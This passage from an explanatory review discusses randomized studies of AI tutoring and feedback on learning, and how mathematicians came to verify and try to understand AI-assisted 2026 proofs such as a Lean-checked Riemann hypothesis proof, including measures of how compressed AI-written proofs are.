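- a conversation in which a tutor asked questions until the person found the equation or the tutor had replied six times.

The same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote both kinds of explanation and acted as the tutor. One participant began with x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked for the perimeter of a yard without a gate, and the participant gave 2x + 2y. The participant then removed a whole side to make room for the gate. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side, and the participant wrote the correct equation. Across this group, participants corrected 131 of 206 mistakes (64%) with the tutor's help.

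Everyone then took a test without help. On the three questions that were harder versions of the practice problems, people who had talked with the tutor scored 9 percentage points higher than people who had read explanations, with a margin of error from just above zero to about 18 points. The tutored group did no better on the other two questions, one about a skill the practice hadn't covered and one that combined several skills.

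The written explanations helped little beyond showing the correct answer. The reported results imply that people who read an explanation, either a general one or one about their own mistake, scored about 4 points higher than people who saw only the equation, with an uncertainty range of roughly −5 to 13 points. A modest benefit is possible, but the study doesn't establish one. Explaining a person's own mistake was no more effective than the general explanation. People still rated feedback as more helpful when it included an explanation or a conversation than when it gave only the equation.

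This is direct evidence that what people learn from a model depends on more than whether the model is right, because the model had the correct equation in every condition. But it isn't evidence that some models teach better than their accuracy would suggest, since Asher and colleagues tested only one model. The tutor's advantage may also come from extra practice, because people spent 13.3 minutes practicing with the tutor and about 7 minutes in the other groups, and each question from the tutor gave them another chance to try. Giving the other groups more problems to fill the same time would have tested this.

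Scores on the type of question people had failed at the start rose from 15% to 64%, by similar amounts in every group. No group skipped practice, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from practice. Some of it would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers selected people who had failed this type of question, and some of them would have done better on a second try.

Trattner mentions another experiment that varied the explanation, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2025. People had to recommend exercises, and explanations that addressed a likely misconception improved their performance without the AI immediately afterward more than explanations that covered only the AI's choice.

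### Changing how people use the AI

People can also learn to use the same AI differently. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave general guidance unless they explicitly asked for the full answer. Between problems, some people saw a summary of how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The summary roughly halved the odds that they would ask for complete answers and raised the odds of a correct answer on the later test by a factor of 1.51. That would raise a 50% chance of solving a problem to about 60%.

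Other participants earned 10 points for a correct answer without AI or with only general guidance, but 1 point if they asked for the full solution. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that this reward changed behavior or test scores.

*Beyond Access* (2026) compared guided use of a language model, unrestricted use and no use in an undergraduate statistics course. On the last of three quizzes taken without help, the guided group scored 23 points higher than the group with no model (interval 5 to 39). Its lead on the final exam was 14 points, but the interval (−3 to 31) included zero. The last quiz probably exaggerates the benefit because it showed the clearest difference of the three, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory.

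### Effects over weeks and years

Asher et al. and Liu et al. tested people immediately after the AI was removed, so the results could be different a week later. People might forget what the tutor taught them, or recover their persistence once they are used to working alone again.

Studies run in courses can follow people for longer. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes an experiment in which randomly chosen students in a proof-writing course got access to AI help earlier than the rest. Those students scored higher on homework, but their scores on a later exam without AI were not significantly different from the other students' scores.

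Asher and colleagues report the longest randomized trial here, which covered 18 middle schools over two years. It tested Khanmigo, a tutor that asks questions instead of giving answers, in daily remedial mathematics sessions. Standardized test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per year, similar to the gain from practice on the same company's exercises without a language model. In a meta-analysis of 36 studies, human tutoring raised scores by about 0.32 standard deviations.

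However, students used Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, so this result doesn't show that it explained things badly. The tutor in Asher and colleagues' experiment started a conversation after every attempt, so students could not ignore it in the same way. Nobody has yet tested whether starting conversations like this would produce larger gains over two years.

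## The AI proofs of 2026 and human understanding of them

The grandmasters in the last section had AlphaZero's moves but no explanation of them. Mathematicians were in a similar position in 2026, when AI systems began to prove major theorems. Computers can check such proofs step by step, so people can be sure that a theorem is true before anyone understands why.

### A proof checked in a day

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the points where this function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

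On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against a small set of logical rules, but no paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

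A proof that passes Lean's checks could still mislead people if Lean had a bug, or if the code proved something other than the intended theorem. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes checks for the first problem. All 175,187 files passed, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors.

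*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how mathematicians dealt with the second. Alpöge had proved the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts had written and vetted that version years earlier. An earlier draft of it depended on the arbitrary value that Lean gives the function at a point where it is undefined. If that value had been zero, the hypothesis as stated would have been trivially false, so the current version excludes the point.

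The organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof on November 21. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement, in which they express "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

### Understanding debt

Alpöge wrote in his note that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics surrounding the argument. Fukui, a psychiatrist who describes himself as an outsider to mathematics, uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and having a full account of why.

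The debt matters because mathematicians reuse methods as well as results. The proof centers on a long chain of constructions, and Claude suggested setting the chain's length to the square root of the number up to which the argument counts primes. Fukui argues that nobody can apply the idea to another problem unless someone understands why that length works. In his view, the debt remains until people can use the ideas, even if an AI writes an excellent account of the proof.

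Work on this began immediately. By November 22, Rubinstein had used Claude and two other AI systems to produce a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The guide is unfinished and assumes thirteen hypotheses without proving them. Three days after the certification, three mathematicians proposed an open collaboration, called a Polymath project, whose goals included a human-readable proof.

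When the proof was released, it was certainly correct but gave readers almost no explanation. This doesn't show that Claude is bad at explaining. Alpöge published only code because he thought it inappropriate to post an enormous unreadable document, and the first guides appeared within days. Nobody has measured how well Claude can explain the argument to a number theorist who asks.

A proof found with AI can also be easy to explain. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) contrasts two pieces of work on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to work on the question, and Buckmaster explained their main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. OpenAI used about ten thousand software agents for its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which it released in September with a 166-page text and 616,000 lines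 of Lean. When Gamburd wrote, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole text.

Gamburd blames the way developers train such systems. A proof checker rewards any valid proof, whether or not anyone can follow it. OpenAI saw a similar problem in its prover-verifier experiment when it rewarded only correct answers. The contrast also has a simpler explanation, since Buckmaster had spent a year on the problem and could explain ideas he had helped to develop.

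A readable text may also differ from the proof that the computer checked. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) cites critics who compared the two versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one step, the text requires four additional derivatives, while the Lean version uses five. The critics did not claim that the written proof was wrong, but a reader who trusts it because the Lean code passed its checks may be trusting a slightly different argument.

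### Measuring compression

Some researchers have looked for signs of the problem in the structure of AI-written proofs. They measure compression, which means shortening a proof by proving a fact once and then citing it.

Suppose a proof uses the same fact three times, and the fact takes 10 steps to prove. Proving it each time takes 30 steps. Proving it once, naming it, and citing it three times takes 14 steps by Aryal's method of counting, because the name and each citation add one step.

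Naming a fact that the proof uses only once makes the proof longer. Aryal's example is a proof that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The proof first states that a ≤ c and then draws the conclusion. Because it uses a ≤ c only once, stating it separately doesn't shorten the proof.

Aryal compared Mathlib with 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. For each proof, let S be its size with everything written out, A its size using whichever of the author's named facts save space, and G its size if the author had named every repeated piece worth naming. The share of available compression that a collection achieves is

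(sum of log₂(S/A) over all proofs) / (sum of log₂(S/G) over all proofs).

In an invented example where S = 64, A = 32 and G = 16, the author halved the proof's length once when two halvings were possible, so the share is 50%.

| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available compression achieved | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same, for proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |
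| Proofs that their intermediate claims make longer | 13% | 26% | 40% |

The second row leaves out proofs that call Lean's automatic tools, which fill in routine steps with long, repetitive output that no author can tidy. The gap is smaller in that row but still there.

The percentages overstate the difference. On average, the named facts in OpenAI's proofs saved slightly more space than those in Mathlib's. OpenAI achieved a smaller share because its proofs contained about three times as much removable repetition. Naming all of it would shorten OpenAI's proofs by only about 5% on average, and Mathlib's by less than 1%.

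A December 2026 paper on "compression debt" reports a much larger gap. The term refers to how much of a proof its author writes out in full instead of splitting into named results that others can use. According to Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written summary, the paper compares 192 main theorems from OpenAI's agents with those of 51 human-led projects and with Mathlib. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were roughly twenty times as long.

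The two results need not conflict, because Aryal measured repetition within proofs of all kinds, including minor ones, while the December paper measured the total length of proofs of main theorems. A short statement can also be very hard to prove, so some of the twentyfold gap may come from harder theorems.

The December paper also found that later authors, both people and AI agents, were less likely to build on a theorem with more compression debt. This is closer to evidence about readers because it records whether anyone used a result. But people can cite a theorem without reading its proof, and some theorems may have gone unused because they were too specialized to be useful.

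### Euclid's propositions proved again

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, avoided the problem of comparing different theorems by having Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, a model could cite only Euclid's basic assumptions, his definitions and earlier propositions, and couldn't see his proof.

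About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human text. The models' proofs were also longer, averaging 375 words for GPT-6 Astra, 568 for Opus and 702 for Fable, while those in the standard English translation averaged 314.

Li and colleagues describe this style as building from the ground up and suggest it may help explain why mathematicians find AI proofs hard to interpret, since a proof from first principles can obscure its connection to familiar results. But about two-thirds of Opus's proofs followed the same logical path as Euclid's and differed only in how much detail they cited. Euclid often leaves a definition or assumption implicit, so a student might find Opus's longer version easier because it states the assumption behind each step.

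### Why structure is only indirect evidence

A shorter proof is not necessarily easier to understand. When people judged two proofs about rooks for the ProofRank benchmark, they found the longer one simpler. Letovsky (2026) reasonably argues in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that size still matters, since a proof written in familiar concepts is usually both shorter and clearer, but he allows that other criteria may matter too.

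The Riemann proof is a more dramatic example. A rewrite on November 25 reduced it from about 17 million lines to 112,827. That should make it easier to study, but it did not produce a proof that people could read and understand.

Aryal's measure also penalizes steps that may help a reader. Someone new to inequalities would probably like to see a ≤ c stated on its own line, although the proof uses it only once. In Mathlib, 74% of named intermediate claims are of this kind, so human authors evidently name facts for reasons other than saving space. The measure applies to the compiled form of a proof, which people rarely read, and it detects repetition only when the repeated pieces are identical.

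The purpose of a proof also affects its structure. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counted facts that authors prove inside a longer proof, where nobody else can cite them. Four AI-written libraries had 0.81 to 3.22 of these per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in three human-written ones. But a collection of one-off proofs by Mathlib contributors had 0.89. Some of what looks like an AI style may therefore be the style of anyone who only wants to prove one result.

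Purpose doesn't explain every difference between the AI and human work. In the AI-written libraries, 14% to 37% of the contents were private, meaning other files can't use them, compared with 3.3% in the one-off human proofs and at most about 4% in the human-written libraries.

### A test with readers

In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) tested understanding directly. Their system uses AI models to translate a written proof into Lean and link the two versions. A reader can then choose a number and see each step worked out for it, or click a claim to see which earlier steps it depends on.

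According to one theorem, x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x greater than 2. The proof factors x² − 1 into (x − 1)(x + 1). If the reader chooses x = 2, the result is 3, which is prime, and the system marks the steps that fail. She can see that the first factor is 1, which is why x must be greater than 2.

Sixteen computer science undergraduates studied one pair of theorems with this system and another pair with an ordinary written proof and Google's Gemini chatbot. They had 15 minutes per pair. Afterwards, without the proofs, they described each main proof in their own words and answered questions about it.

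| | Explorable proofs | Written proof and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions preferred by an instructor, first pair | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Descriptions preferred by an instructor, second pair | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Average score on the other questions (out of 3) | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Proof steps put in the right position | 59.0% | 63.9% |

The instructor did not know which tool each student had used. The difference in putting steps in order could easily be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant.

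One question asked how to extend the theorem that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. A student who had used the explorable proof correctly answered that you could change the spacing between the numbers and adjust the added constant. If the numbers are two apart, for example, the constant becomes 16, and 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 = 121, or 11². A student who had used the chatbot noticed a similar pattern but kept the constant at 1. Both students had the median score for their condition.

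This is good evidence, though from a small sample, that how well people understand a correct proof can depend on the help they get. The preference for the descriptions is less convincing than the scores on the questions. The instructor explained one choice by praising precise notation, which students could have copied from the worked formulas the system shows them. Two graders also agreed only moderately on how much understanding the descriptions showed.

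The study also suggests a use for formal proofs that people can't easily read, since the Lean code supplied the worked examples and the links between steps. But Kambhamettu and colleagues used short undergraduate proofs and had the Lean version follow the written one closely. Alpöge's argument is far longer, and he released no written proof to follow.

### Exposition as a target

AI systems may themselves get better at explaining proofs. In his August essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) says that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and rush through the new ideas. He calls exposition a "fuzzier" target than verification, since no program can settle whether a text is clear, but he expects AI's exposition to improve considerably if its mathematical abilities continue to grow.

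Some AI write-ups are already acceptable to experts. Tao describes a test in which four AI systems attempted ten unpublished research problems, and referees judged the solutions for correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions.

Tao also warns that developers could polish exposition too much. Human authors tend to leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to judge where to slow down. A text that makes every step look equally easy might be pleasant to read but hard to learn from. Tao says that struggling through Jean Bourgain's papers as a young mathematician taught him how Bourgain thought.

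One mathematician's experience is weak evidence, and many readers would presumably have given up. But the warning is consistent with earlier results in which people rated explanations as helpful but did not judge answers any better with them. Training models on readers' ratings of clarity may remove the difficulties that readers learn from along with those that only waste time.

### Whether a proof must bring understanding

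De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. Part of their case is that a proof lets a person believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because in principle she can go through the argument herself. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted the code can't do that.

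But she can rerun the check, as dozens of people did within a day. This gives her better grounds for believing the theorem than a mathematician's assurance would, though it doesn't explain why the theorem holds. Mathematicians also relied on one another's word long before AI. Fukui notes that no referee ever read the whole original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to hundreds of articles.

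*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) makes the related argument that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know. This is persuasive about choosing questions but too strong for the Riemann hypothesis, because some uses of that result don't require anyone to understand the proof. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis, and those theorems no longer depend on that assumption. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, has also used Alpöge's result in Lean to derive inequalities about whole numbers.

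Establishing the truth therefore has value by itself, and understanding can come later. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians spent years writing fuller accounts before the field accepted it. But Perelman understood his own argument, so his readers were working out ideas that someone already understood. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof to take years.

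The demand for insight is much older than these AI systems, so it seems unfair of Letovsky to say that people who complain about missing insight are moving the goalposts once AI has reached them. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, criticizing and using it. In *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, Goedecke (2026) quotes a declaration by almost five thousand mathematicians that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Until recently the proxy worked well, since a person usually had to understand a problem deeply to solve it.

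The plan to establish truth first and understanding later also depends on someone having time to study the proofs. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call this industrial pollution and argue that mathematicians don't have enough attention to sort through it. Their point about attention is sound, though "pollution" is a harsh word for results that may well be true. People started explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within days because the problem is so famous, but many of the other results may wait much longer for a reader.
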